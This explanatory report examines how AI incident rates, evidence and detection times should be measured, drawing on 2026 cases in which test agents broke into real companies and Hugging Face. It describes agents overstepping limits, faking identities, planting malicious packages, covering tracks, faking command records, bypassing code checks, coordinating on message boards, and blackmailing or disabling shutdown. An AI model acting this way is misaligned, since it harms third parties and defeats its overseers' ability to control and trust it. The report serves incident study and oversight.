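The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident at the end of July 2026. Its *Incident Report*, published that August, covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. Agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

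In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and created several fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code. The agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

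AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had turned off the developers' cyber classifiers, as was normal in its tests. The agents did not break out of their sandbox. Anthropic had failed to check that internet access was closed, while AISI had not anticipated what agents would do with open access. A report that blamed the Claude incidents on a misconfiguration alone would be of little help to AISI, whose network was working as planned.

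The two cases still had much in common. AISI had not told its agents not to use the internet in this way or manipulate people, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed such instructions. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it had to go out of scope to solve the exercise. But some agents acted the same way when they had all the instructions they needed for the intended solution, so the apparent impossibility of the task was at most a contributing condition.

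### Whether rare conditions are reassuring

OpenAI describes the Hugging Face incident as an outlier that arose from "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. Any incident looks unlikely once someone has listed everything that had to coincide, so a reader might wrongly conclude from this description that there is little to worry about. OpenAI doesn't draw that conclusion and has changed its training and security since.

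Even if dangerous conditions rarely coincide, they can cause incidents when a laboratory carries out many runs. Suppose that the conditions coincide in one run out of 10,000, and that the model does harm in half of those cases. A laboratory that carries out 100,000 independent runs should expect five incidents, and its chance of having none is less than 1 percent. Anthropic says that evaluators run cyber evaluations many thousands of times, and that these tests favour models that persist and find ways around obstacles.

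In practice the runs are not independent, because they share settings and tasks. The four Claude incidents all took place in exercises from one outside firm. The unlucky choice of company name led Opus 4.7 to target the same real business in four runs. Agents face ExploitGym's unsolved tasks whenever someone runs the full benchmark. A laboratory may therefore go a long time without an incident and then have several from the same cause.

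The conditions also seem less rare than OpenAI's description suggests. OpenAI's agents had run into blocked tasks and started leaving each other messages in May. OpenAI concedes that, at the scale of its training, it is hard to ensure that every problem has a solution of the intended kind. When Anthropic froze changes to its training environments in April 2026, it flagged more than 10 percent of those in use for problems that included broken tasks, misconfigurations and opportunities to cheat. That figure covers more than impossible tasks, but it is far too high for faulty environments to be considered rare.

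All of this concerns laboratories and testers. Customers also give agents impossible tasks and vague permissions, but they rarely tell them to attack something, and they normally use models with the safeguards on. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, but says it doesn't know how often conditions like those in its simulation occur there. Behaviour that is rare in a single customer session may not be rare over a year of a company's testing, so a report that uses the word "rare" should specify what was counted.

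Anthropic has since turned several of these preconditions into rules for outside testers. Testers should confirm that each exercise is solvable in principle, state what is in and out of scope, and phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that the model has no access may turn out to be false. Confirming that an exercise is solvable will be the hardest rule to follow, since experts can't always tell whether a flaw is exploitable. It is easier to give the model a working way to give up, which helps even when nobody has noticed that the task is broken. In a capability test, however, a model that can quit without penalty may abandon tasks it could have solved.

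## How often it happens

A frequency is the number of times something happened divided by the number of times it could have happened. A statement such as "we found three incidents" gives only the first number. Nobody reads every transcript, so a report that gives a frequency also has to describe how people searched for the events and how many they probably missed.

### Rare conditions or a reluctant model

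An incident needs its preconditions, and then it needs the model to act on them. The rate is therefore a product of two probabilities:

rate = P(preconditions occur) × P(behaviour given the preconditions)

The second factor is the model's propensity under those conditions.

In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents across six runs, or about 4 runs per 100,000. Two very different situations could produce this figure. The preconditions might have come together in only eight runs, with Claude attacking in six of them, in which case anyone who recreated the conditions would see an attack three times out of four. Or they might have come together in 60,000 runs, with Claude attacking in one out of every 10,000, in which case someone could run the test for weeks without seeing an attack.

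Other evidence points towards the first situation. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time in the simulated copy of its incident. The UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given its agents internet access, recorded unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. That is roughly 1,900 times the rate in Anthropic's search. The comparison is loose, because the institute used a different exercise and mix of models, and counted any unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, not only break-ins. But such a large gap is hard to explain unless the preconditions were rare in Anthropic's runs.

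The two factors can also change independently. If a laboratory closes its network properly, the first factor falls to nearly zero, but the model is still as likely to attack when it has the opportunity. A better-behaved model can produce more incidents if people use it more. At the rates in Anthropic's simulation, 100 such situations would lead to about 80 harmful runs with Mythos 5, and 300 would lead to about 90 with Opus 5.

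### Two searches with different denominators

After it found a fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training environments, logs from subagents (helper agents that take on part of a task), and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents again, in seven runs, and no other case of similar or worse severity.

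| Runs with a break-in | Denominator | Rate per 100 million |
|---:|---|---:|
| 6 | 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet | 4,300 |
| 7 | 9.2 million transcripts flagged for signs of internet access | 76 |
| 7 | 481 million transcripts of many kinds | 1.5 |

The rate falls almost 3,000-fold from the top row to the bottom, for reasons that have almost nothing to do with the model's behaviour. The numerator grew by one run while the denominator grew by about 480 million transcripts, most of which offered little or no opportunity for a break-in. A model solving a maths problem without a network connection can't attack a real company, even if it is willing to. The units also differ, because a run with several subagents can leave several transcripts, so the 481 million transcripts represent fewer runs.

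The 141,006 runs are a better denominator, but they still mix many situations. Four of the six harmful runs were Opus 4.7's, all in one exercise. To learn how often Opus 4.7 attacks in that exercise, you would have to divide those four runs by the number of times it took the exercise with the internet open. The rate would be 80% if it took the exercise five times, but 1% if it took it 400 times.

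A laboratory that planned another 100,000 tests in the same mix, with the same network mistake, could expect about four break-ins. The rate of 1.5 per 100 million describes how rare these break-ins were in everything Anthropic searched, but it would badly mislead a tester about to give Claude a hacking exercise on a live network.

### What the first search missed

Anthropic wanted to disclose the July incidents quickly, so it had AI agents search for the relevant transcripts. The agents missed a whole set from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the set in August while gathering material for METR, scanned it, and found the January incident with Opus 4.6.

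The missed case was serious. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, the model gained administrator-level access to an outside system, read one person's private information, and stopped only when it ran out of computing budget. The discovery also changed the timeline, since Anthropic had said in July that the earliest incidents dated to April.

The search missed the fourth incident because its transcript was not among the 141,006 runs chosen for review. The counts of incidents and runs were therefore both too low, and a reader in July had no way to tell.

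A search's sensitivity is the share of real events it finds. The first search found three of the four incidents now known, so its sensitivity was 75%, or lower if other incidents remain undiscovered. The rate that investigators report is the real rate multiplied by the sensitivity of their search.

Anthropic's second search found all four known incidents, which is some evidence that it works. But people had already found these incidents by other means, so they may have been easier to find than most. About 472 million transcripts never got past the first scan, and any break-in that left none of the signs the scan looked for would still be among them.

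METR ran into the same difficulty when it used AI classifiers to count behaviours in the OpenAI transcripts. One classifier found that at least 20% of agents had shown clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%. Another found 96 transcripts in which agents had faked the record of a command. METR gave this count as a minimum because it knew of several cases the classifier had missed, including one by the agent that started the main message board.

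### Agents that followed one another

About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents used the main message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR gives the number launched only as "tens of thousands", and OpenAI withheld some quantitative details about the experiments. The share of agents that joined the attack would be about 3.5% if OpenAI launched 20,000 and about 0.8% if it launched 90,000.

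Breaking the overall rate into two steps is more informative. Of 20,000 agents, 6% found the board and 58% of those joined the attack, or 3.5% overall. The 58% probably understates willingness to join, because some agents on the board may have finished before the attack began. METR looked separately at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started. More than 90% of them joined, although some may have done so only briefly.

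The agents were not independent trials, because one agent's outcome changed the odds for the others. On 11 July, participation among agents on the board climbed from about 20% to over 90% after one agent confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. Hundreds of agents joined because that one had succeeded. If it had failed, the attack might have stayed small, or another agent might have found the same method a few hours later, and we can't tell which from a single launch.

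Statisticians adjust for this by calculating an effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would carry the same information. For groups of equal size, the usual formula is

effective size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where n is the total number of trials, m is the number in each group, and ρ is the correlation between members of a group, from 0 (no connection) to 1 (identical outcomes). Take 1,200 agents in a single group with a correlation of just 0.1. The formula gives 1,200 / 120.9, or about ten. The real correlation is unknown, but after 11 July it was probably well above 0.1.

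The message boards are better evidence of a recurring tendency. METR found that on 8 July, agents set up one board about five hours before another agent, unaware of it, started the main one. Other agents had built a board in May. The agents seem to have come up with the idea separately, though later models may have learned the habit from earlier episodes in training. Agents in these conditions seem to build message boards fairly readily. How often a board leads to an attack as large as the one on Hugging Face is much less certain, because there has been only one such attack.

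Runs can also be linked without communicating, as the four Opus 4.7 runs were by their shared exercise. Similarly, Anthropic notes that in replays, taking more samples from the same recorded actions adds very little precision because the samples are highly correlated.

### How much a small count can support

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in 95 out of 100 repetitions. It shows how far chance alone could have moved the result.

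The search found six harmful runs out of 141,006. If the true average for a search of this size were 2.2 harmful runs, six or more would turn up only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 13.1, six or fewer would turn up only 2.5% of the time. Dividing both averages by 141,006 gives an interval from 1.6 to 9.3 per 100,000 runs. The upper end is about six times the lower end, so this count couldn't show that a new model was twice as safe as an old one.

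Even that interval is too narrow, because it treats the four Opus 4.7 runs as independent. Counting three incidents instead gives a rate of 2.1 per 100,000, with an interval from 0.4 to 6.2. Neither interval accounts for transcripts that the search missed, and neither applies to other populations. The second search covered a different population, so its rate of 1.5 per 100 million doesn't contradict either interval, even though it lies far outside both.

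The true rate can be above zero even when no events are observed. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no events in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives almost exactly 3/n when n is large. So if a model does no harm in 1,000 independent runs, the upper 95% bound on its rate is about 3 in 1,000. The limit of about 6% for Opus 4.7 after the operator's prohibition comes from the same rule, assuming 48 replays.

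Applying the rule requires n, the number of runs. In August 2026, METR (2026) announced that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, but it didn't say how many runs it had scanned. If the scan covered 3,000 runs, the rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. If it covered 300,000, the limit would be one in 100,000. If a scan finds only 75% of real events, the bound rises from 3/n to 4/n.

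METR also used random sampling to check how complete its OpenAI data were. It drew 100 messages from the board and tried to find the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this, METR concluded that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. By the rule, even if METR had traced all 100 messages, up to about 3% of the activity could still have come from agents outside the dataset.

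That is good enough for describing a swarm of hundreds of agents, but random sampling works badly for very rare events. Suppose Anthropic read a million of the 472 million transcripts that its first scan set aside, and found no break-ins. The upper bound would be 3 per million, or about 1,400 break-ins in the whole set. The real number is probably far lower, since these transcripts showed no sign of internet access. A better test would be to plant several kinds of artificial break-ins among the transcripts and see how many the scan flags.

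### What incident counts measure

Most public counts of AI incidents have no denominator, and they depend heavily on who was looking for incidents. The AI Incident Database can include an event only after someone has made it public, which can take months.

Google's case took about four months to become public. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini models gained unauthorised access to three companies' systems in May 2026, during an exercise run by Irregular, which also ran the exercises in the Claude incidents. Google confirmed this in September, after The Wall Street Journal had reported it. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) says Google kept quiet about it for months. A count of public cases in August would have missed all three break-ins.

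Meta's case surfaced in August, when CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* reported a break-in that Meta confirmed. The disclosures cluster in the summer of 2026 partly because companies were searching for such cases, so the timing alone doesn't show that models suddenly started attacking companies then. Anthropic began its review on 23 July in response to OpenAI's disclosure two days earlier, and the two victims it could reach had not noticed anything. Without the Hugging Face incident, the Claude cases might have stayed unknown for much longer. The Google and Anthropic cases also share a testing firm, so they are weaker evidence of an industry-wide problem than two unrelated cases would be.

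A count can also come from a survey. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. According to The Decoder, these included sandbox escapes, fabricated results and attempts to cover tracks. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, which makes the count much harder to dismiss than a collection of press reports. But the total counts a sandbox escape and a fabricated result equally, and 44 incidents could come from a thousand agent sessions or a hundred million. A company that kept better logs, or shared more of them, would also tend to contribute more incidents.

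By September, a far larger number was circulating. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating "tens of thousands" of incidents. Her unnamed sources defined "incident" very broadly, counting failed attempts as well as successful ones and including some tests in which the companies were trying to make their models misbehave. Most of the incidents were not known to have caused real-world harm.

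The jump from 44 to tens of thousands is therefore little evidence that agents were behaving worse. Mills's sources said the companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, and misbehaviour in 2% of 500,000 runs would produce 10,000 incidents. The larger number is also compatible with Anthropic's finding of four serious cases in 481 million transcripts, because Anthropic was looking for break-ins of a certain severity and most of the other incidents fall below that threshold.

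Mills also reports that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in a set of adversarial tests where the task couldn't be solved any other way. This rate applies only to tests like these. Most tests presumably don't require an escape, so multiplying the rate by all of Anthropic's test runs would greatly overstate the number of attempts.

Better reporting can make a developer look worse. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed six more incidents on 16 September 2026, while it was introducing a new process for staff to report safety problems. A month later it disclosed four more. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI rated two of these "critical" but had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened. On a chart of incidents by disclosure date, OpenAI's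 record would get sharply worse that autumn, while a developer that had never searched its transcripts would have a clean record. Plotting incidents by the date they happened would remove some of this distortion, but the counts for the most recent months would still be too low because some incidents would not yet have been discovered or disclosed.

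## Whether others can check and reproduce it

Most of the published rates come from companies that counted their own models' misbehaviour, so outsiders have good reason to want to check them. People use the word "reproducible" for three different things when they discuss an AI incident:

- **The event:** outsiders can confirm that the incident took place, using traces it left or somebody else's records.
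- **The flaw:** someone can trigger the same software weakness again on another copy of the software.
- **The behaviour:** the model does the same thing when someone runs it again under the same conditions.

Two companies hold matching records of the Hugging Face break-in, and the maker of OpenAI's package service has confirmed the flaws in it. But OpenAI has restricted access to the model that carried out most of the attack, so outsiders can't test whether it would attack again.

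### Confirming that it happened

Security companies publish threat reports largely so that other defenders can look for the same attacker. In an article by the technology news site The Stack, a security specialist known as djnn says these reports usually include domain names, file hashes, the attackers' email and network addresses, dates, tools, and a mapping of the attackers' techniques to ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of attack methods. A company that finds one of those addresses in its own logs on the reported dates has evidence that doesn't depend on the report's author.

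Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 contained none of these indicators. It described the victims only by sector and mentioned kinds of tools, such as network scanners and password crackers, without naming any. Djnn complained that little of the information was verifiable. Kostas T, an information security consultant, objected that Anthropic had shown off what Claude could do without giving defenders "a single IOC" (indicator of compromise). The Stack contrasted this with a report that the security firm Volexity had published a month earlier, which also described a group Volexity believed to be using language models but did include indicators.

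Indicators would have let other defenders confirm the campaign, but they would have settled less than the critics implied. A file hash can help to confirm an intrusion, but it can't show whether a person or a model typed the commands. Volexity acknowledged that no single piece of data can prove that an attacker used a language model, so it relied on a combination of signs, including the attacker's pace and some nonsensical decisions. The evidence that Claude did the work is in Anthropic's logs, so even a long list of indicators would have left the 80 to 90 percent figure unchecked.

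The Hugging Face incident is much better confirmed. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with another company. It contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation. Hugging Face had also found the network name of OpenAI's package service and the same outside storage account. The two companies had arrived at the same details from different records. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face's own forensic analysis found roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days.

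### What to withhold and what to share instead

A public report may leave out details for good reasons. Victims may not want anyone to know they were vulnerable, and stolen data may concern people who had no part in the incident. If investigators are still following an attacker, publishing the attacker's addresses warns the attacker to stop using them. Publishing a working exploit helps other attackers until most users have installed the fix.

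Some reasons for withholding details last longer than others. Fixing a flaw removes much of the danger in describing it, and an investigation eventually ends, but a victim's interest in privacy may continue for years. A report should therefore give the reason for each omission and, where possible, a date for reconsidering it. Something useful can usually be shared in the meantime.

| Detail withheld | Main reason | What to share instead |
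|---|---|---|
| Victims' names | Privacy | Number, sector and country, with a private notice to each victim |
| Attackers' addresses and file hashes | Active investigation | A private list for trusted defenders, published later |
| Working exploit | Help to attackers | The class of flaw, the affected versions and the fix |
| Full transcript | Any of these, or trade secrets | A redacted copy, marked paraphrases, or access for outside reviewers |

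Developers have used several of these substitutes. OpenAI refers to one affected company only as "Organization 1". METR included more than 100 raw excerpts from the agents' reasoning in its private report to OpenAI, but OpenAI allowed it to publish only 30. METR paraphrased others in curly brackets, so readers can tell which words are the model's own. Anthropic went further and published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, which lets anyone dispute the company's reading.

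Privacy and active investigations probably don't justify withholding every indicator in a case like GTG-1002, because the address of an attacker's server doesn't necessarily identify a victim. File hashes might not have helped much in that case, though, because searching for the hash of one of the operators' open-source tools would also turn up many legitimate users.

### Triggering the flaw again

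For its package service, OpenAI ran a copy of Artifactory, a product of the software company JFrog, on its own servers. OpenAI reported the flaws to JFrog, and the two companies worked together to reproduce them and check the patches. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) confirms that the flaws were previously unknown and announces a fix for all customers. This is strong evidence that the flaws were real, since JFrog knows its own code and has little to gain from admitting to flaws its product doesn't have.

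Outsiders can look up the flaws in JFrog's public list, which gives each one a CVE number (an identifier from a shared catalogue of vulnerabilities), a severity rating, and the affected and fixed versions. JFrog added 13 entries for Artifactory on 27 July and many more in August. Anyone with an affected version can also test for a flaw on a private machine without using an AI model. If the flaw is there and the settings are right, the exploit should normally work every time.

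The list doesn't identify which flaws the agents used. *Before the Hugging Face Breach*, a news article written soon after the July entries appeared, found that at least three of those entries credited OpenAI researchers, and it raised the question of whether these were the flaws from the incident. OpenAI's later technical report links one August entry, CVE-2026-66384, to its agents, which used the flaw to plant a doctored file in the service's cache. JFrog's description of the flaw fits that account, but OpenAI lists this attack among those that did not contribute to the Hugging Face break-in. A report should give the CVE number, where there is one, for each step, so that readers don't mistake an entry like this for confirmation of the route to Hugging Face.

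A second notice of the same flaws may not independently confirm them. *Kwetsbaarheden verholpen in JFrog Artifactory* (2026), from the Dutch national cybersecurity centre (NCSC), refers readers to JFrog's pages and OpenAI's incident statement. It is useful to administrators who need to install the fix, but it probably adds no separate evidence.

Vendor confirmation also doesn't establish who found the flaw, since a person could have discovered it and credited the model. The evidence that agents found it comes from OpenAI's records of their runs, not from JFrog's patch. Outsiders can do even less to check the weaknesses in Hugging Face's own systems. They can't install last July's version of its online service, and probing the live one without permission would itself be an attack.

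### Replaying a recorded run

A model's behaviour is harder to reproduce than a software flaw because the same input can produce different outputs. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates how likely each possible next token is, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A different choice early in a run can lead to a different plan a hundred actions later. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) cites earlier work that treats this variation as a fundamental limit on reconstructing what an agent did. An exact repeat is very unlikely, so investigators have to ask how often the behaviour recurs.

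Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, argue that a single chain of thought is inadequate evidence of what caused a model's decision, since it is only one of many that the model could have written. Their solution is to keep the beginning of the text and resample the rest. Anthropic applied the same idea to its incidents:

1. The researchers choose a point in the transcript, such as the moment before a harmful action.
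2. They give the model everything up to that point.
3. They let it continue many times, for one turn or several. In the longer replays, a Claude model makes up the results of the commands, since the original systems are no longer there to respond.
4. Another model grades whether each continuation contains the action in question.
5. The researchers calculate how often it does. To test a possible cause, they repeat the process with an edited record.

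The internal research model had stopped its attack after recognising a real company. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point for up to ten actions, the model backed off in only 5.5% of replays, so someone who read only the original transcript would have given it too much credit for stopping. Its earlier mistake was much more typical. In replays of the period when it was testing whether the internet was real, it wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation 75% of the time.

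The 5.5% figure doesn't mean that the other replays would have continued forever. Suppose the model has the same 5.5% chance of stopping in every stretch of ten actions, whatever happened before. The chance that it has stopped after *k* stretches is then

1 − 0.945ᵏ

which is about half after 120 actions and 90% after 400. But the decisions may be closely linked. A model that has settled on a plan may never reconsider it, in which case most runs would go on until something else ended them. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth. Much longer replays would help, because they would show whether the model keeps stopping at the same rate.

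The few stops depended on evidence that the company was real. The model never stopped when the researchers replaced the company's name with a fictional one, and it always stopped when they inserted a statement into its reasoning that the situation was real. After a neutral insertion it stopped 14% of the time, so some of the effect may have come from the interruption itself. Macar and colleagues found that inserted text had small and unstable effects in the decisions they studied, compared with text the model had produced itself. Anthropic's effect was not small, but an insertion shows only what the model does after such a sentence, which it may rarely write on its own.

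Replays also include the model's earlier misbehaviour. By the time the research model recognised the company, its record held more than a thousand actions, including a successful break-in. Replays with a different model are even stranger, because that model has to continue an attack it didn't start. Opus 5 never backed off at the point where the research model had stopped, but it declined to proceed every time at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its malicious package. Mythos 5 declined about 23% of the time at that same point. Opus 5 therefore looks like one of the safest models or one of the worst, depending on the transcript. Replays are good for finding out whether a step was typical given what came before, but they are poor evidence of how often a model would get into that position.

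### Staging the incident again

To find out how often a model reaches that point, researchers have to rebuild the situation and run the model from the beginning. Anthropic did this with an automated auditor, an AI system that sets up a scenario, simulates the systems and people in it, and responds to whatever the tested model does. In the capture-the-flag (CTF) version, the only solution was outside the stated scope, on a simulated internet. A run counted as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted something malicious such as a backdoored package, deceived a person, or broke into a third party's system.

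In this test of 150 runs, Anthropic found severely harmful actions in 82% of runs for Mythos 5, 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. If each model had 150 runs, chance could move the two lower figures by seven or eight points either way, so the two-point gap between them is no reason to prefer Opus 5 to Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5 did clearly worse than both. Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company in four runs, had a rate of only 22%. That incident depended on a coincidence of names, and a model can handle one kind of trap fairly well and still fail on another.

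The percentages are probably higher than a fixed exercise would produce, because the auditor actively tries to elicit misbehaviour.

A further difficulty is that a model that judges the replication to be fake is right, and if it then uploads malware to the fake registry, it hasn't endangered anyone. In 76% of the harmful Mythos 5 runs, the model seemed to treat the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but took the people for bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also took severely harmful actions only after expressing the belief that they were in a simulation.

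The results are still useful, because Mythos 5 also described the real internet as a simulation during its actual incident, while attacking real systems. The staged test probably measures, partly, how readily a model decides that nothing around it is real and then treats that as permission. That habit is dangerous even if the model is right during the test.

Aditya and Gerson, in *Why did my model do that*, distinguish a model that merely notices an artificial setting from one that works out what the test measures and adjusts its behaviour. In their experiment, Kimi K2.5 had to improve an email to investors after discovering that the company's main client used its product to monitor ethnic minorities. The model disclosed the problem at nearly the same rate whether or not it had remarked that the situation might be a test. In Anthropic's CTF test, by contrast, a belief that the setting was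 fake accompanied every case of severe harm. Reports on staged tests should therefore give separate rates for runs with and without remarks that the situation might be a test.

### When a replication fails

In Anthropic's simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident, none of the company's eight production models repeated the attack. The researchers deliberately made the exploits easy, so the test measured willingness more than skill. The models could also find notes from other agents explaining how to carry out the attack. The result is good evidence that these models don't readily attack in this setting.

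The rate of zero is informative partly because the Opus 4.8 variant trained to cheat did attack. This variant served as a positive control, a case where a working test should give a positive result. Without one, a rate of zero might only mean that the attack was impossible in the simulation or that the grader couldn't recognise it.

The failed replication is much weaker evidence about the original incident. OpenAI's models carried out the real attack, whereas Anthropic was testing Claude. Ready-made notes are also a poor substitute for hundreds of agents that answer questions and share new discoveries. According to JFrog, the full chain of events took 3 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour of work by one AI chip). A small simulation could easily miss something that emerges only at that scale.

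The number of runs also limits what zero attacks can show. The error range for the cheating variant's attack rate is roughly 26% to 52%, which would fit about 50 runs. If each production model also had 50 runs and no attacks, its true rate could still be as high as about 6%. Suspecting a simulation may make one model more likely to attack, but another may behave better because it thinks someone is watching. Zero attacks could therefore reflect good conduct in general or only during tests.

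The evidence that the event happened comes from the logs, so a failed replication is not evidence against it. A failed replication should make investigators doubt their account of the preconditions, or suspect that the behaviour is rarer than they thought. They can then restore the missing conditions one at a time, starting with those the simulation simplified most.

### Model forensics

Even if a model repeats an action in every replay, investigators may not know why it does so. In 2026, researchers began to use the term "model forensics" for finding out. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of a model that deletes code meant to monitor it. The model may have been confused, perhaps because it was trying to make a program faster. In that case, a simple filter that blocks deletions without human approval should be enough. If the model was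 trying to escape oversight, it would look for a way around the filter, and the developer would need much stronger measures.

The post defines a harmful action as misalignment if the system knew it violated the user's intent, and as a mistake if the system didn't realise it was causing harm. The argument for investigating before choosing between them rests on ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a more benign explanation. In one, models solving maths problems disabled a mechanism that was about to shut them down, which looked like self-preservation. The behaviour disappeared when researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority over the maths. In another, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people in 86% of runs when it faced deletion, but in 18% after researchers removed a prompt line telling it to consider its ability to keep pursuing its goals.

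These cases show that a frightening action is weak evidence of a frightening motive. They don't show how often the benign explanation is correct, since they were chosen for the post to make this point. Some are also less comforting. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, took overly aggressive actions because of an excessive drive to finish the user's task, and Anthropic's September assessment counts reckless actions by the same model as an earlier form of the misalignment in the incidents it covers. Whether such a drive counts as benign depends on whether the concern is hidden goals or damage.

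*Model Incrimination*, the research paper behind the post, uses a two-step method across six test environments. Investigators first read the chain of thought for possible explanations, then change the environment to see which explanation makes correct predictions. Nobody can directly observe the true motive, so the researchers look for several independent experiments that support the same explanation.

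In one of their cases, the model Kimi K2 Thinking had to commit a small change to a code library, but an automatic check blocked the commit because the library was already full of errors. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the check instead of fixing the errors, violating its instructions. It did this less often when there were fewer errors to fix, as expected if it was avoiding effort. If it had misunderstood the task, it should sometimes have advised another person to leave the errors alone, but it never did. The researchers concluded that the model was taking deliberate shortcuts.

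The researchers were less sure that the model knew the user would object. If it did, it might have tried to hide the shortcut by requesting a narrow review that would miss it, but it didn't request narrow reviews more often after taking a shortcut. However, the model might have recognised the test or failed to see how a narrow review would help. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* recommends changing one's mind very little after a failed prediction like this, unless there is strong reason to think that the test would have caught the behaviour. Aditya and Gerson also warn that changing one factor at a time can mislead, since a real cause can seem irrelevant until researchers remove a stronger one.

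Anthropic's investigation of Mythos 5 found evidence against the company's own innocent explanation for the model's attack. In July, the company thought that the model had attacked because it believed the internet was simulated. If so, stronger evidence that the internet was real should have made it attack less. Researchers replayed the incident with such evidence added just before the model committed to uploading its package. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it continued to act outside its sandbox in about 45% of replays. It abandoned the original upload route only when a line in the record stated outright that the host was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

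The post's definitions don't fit every case. Opus 4.7 assumed it had permission, so it did not knowingly defy anyone, but "mistake" seems too mild for deleting a real user's account without checking. In a case like this, a report should describe what evidence the model had, what it checked and what it did, whichever label the investigators choose.

A developer can disconnect a model within minutes and then spend months working out its motives, but it has to save the right records at the start. Replaying the incident requires at least the full message history and snapshots of the files the model was working with, and even those can't recreate a live website as it was that day. METR found that most of the OpenAI transcripts it received were missing small parts, partly because the agents' computing environments had reset. The transcripts also lacked timestamps for individual actions, so METR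 had to reconstruct them.

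## How long monitoring took to notice

A report also needs accurate times to show how quickly anyone noticed the incident. "Detected within a day" can describe either a security team that stopped an attack or one that looked at an odd alert and let the attack continue.

### Five intervals

Five intervals cover the time between a harmful act and the day the public hears about it:

- **Act to first signal:** how long until an alarm goes off or a person sees something odd.
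- **Signal to correct interpretation:** how long until someone with the power to respond understands what is happening and whom it affects.
- **Interpretation to containment:** how long until the harmful activity stops and can't simply resume.
- **Interpretation to notification:** how long until the victims hear about it.
- **Interpretation to public disclosure:** how long until everyone else does.

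The first three make up monitoring latency. They don't always happen in this order, because engineers can disconnect a machine before they know what went wrong. A report should therefore give the date and time of each event so readers can calculate any interval they need.

Security firms call the time an intruder spends in a system before anyone detects them "dwell time." "Time to detect" usually means much the same thing, averaged over many incidents. Both measures stop at detection, so neither includes the time people took to understand what they had found.

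*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median dwell time rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025 among intrusions investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. The median for espionage was 122 days. Mandiant (2026) links the overall rise to intruders who stayed hidden for longer, often in network-edge devices that lack the usual monitoring. Kutscher doesn't consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI, so these figures mostly describe human attackers. They also exclude undiscovered intrusions, so the true median is probably longer.

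### Early signals at OpenAI

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report. METR (2026) did not examine how OpenAI investigated the incident, so the company's own account is the main evidence for who at OpenAI noticed what. All times in this section are in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left the first note on the package service | No known response |
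| 26 May | Used a flaw in the service to reach the internet | Around this date, an internal team saw messaging and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights on the service | A security tool raised an alert, and staff let the run continue |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the service, causing an outage | Staff found the compromise and rebuilt the service |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and started a new message board | No known response |
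| 11–13 July | Compromised Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their network access |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion |
| 19 July | Broke further into OpenAI's infrastructure | A new alert went off, and staff began stopping the test |
| 20 July | | OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | OpenAI disclosed the incident |

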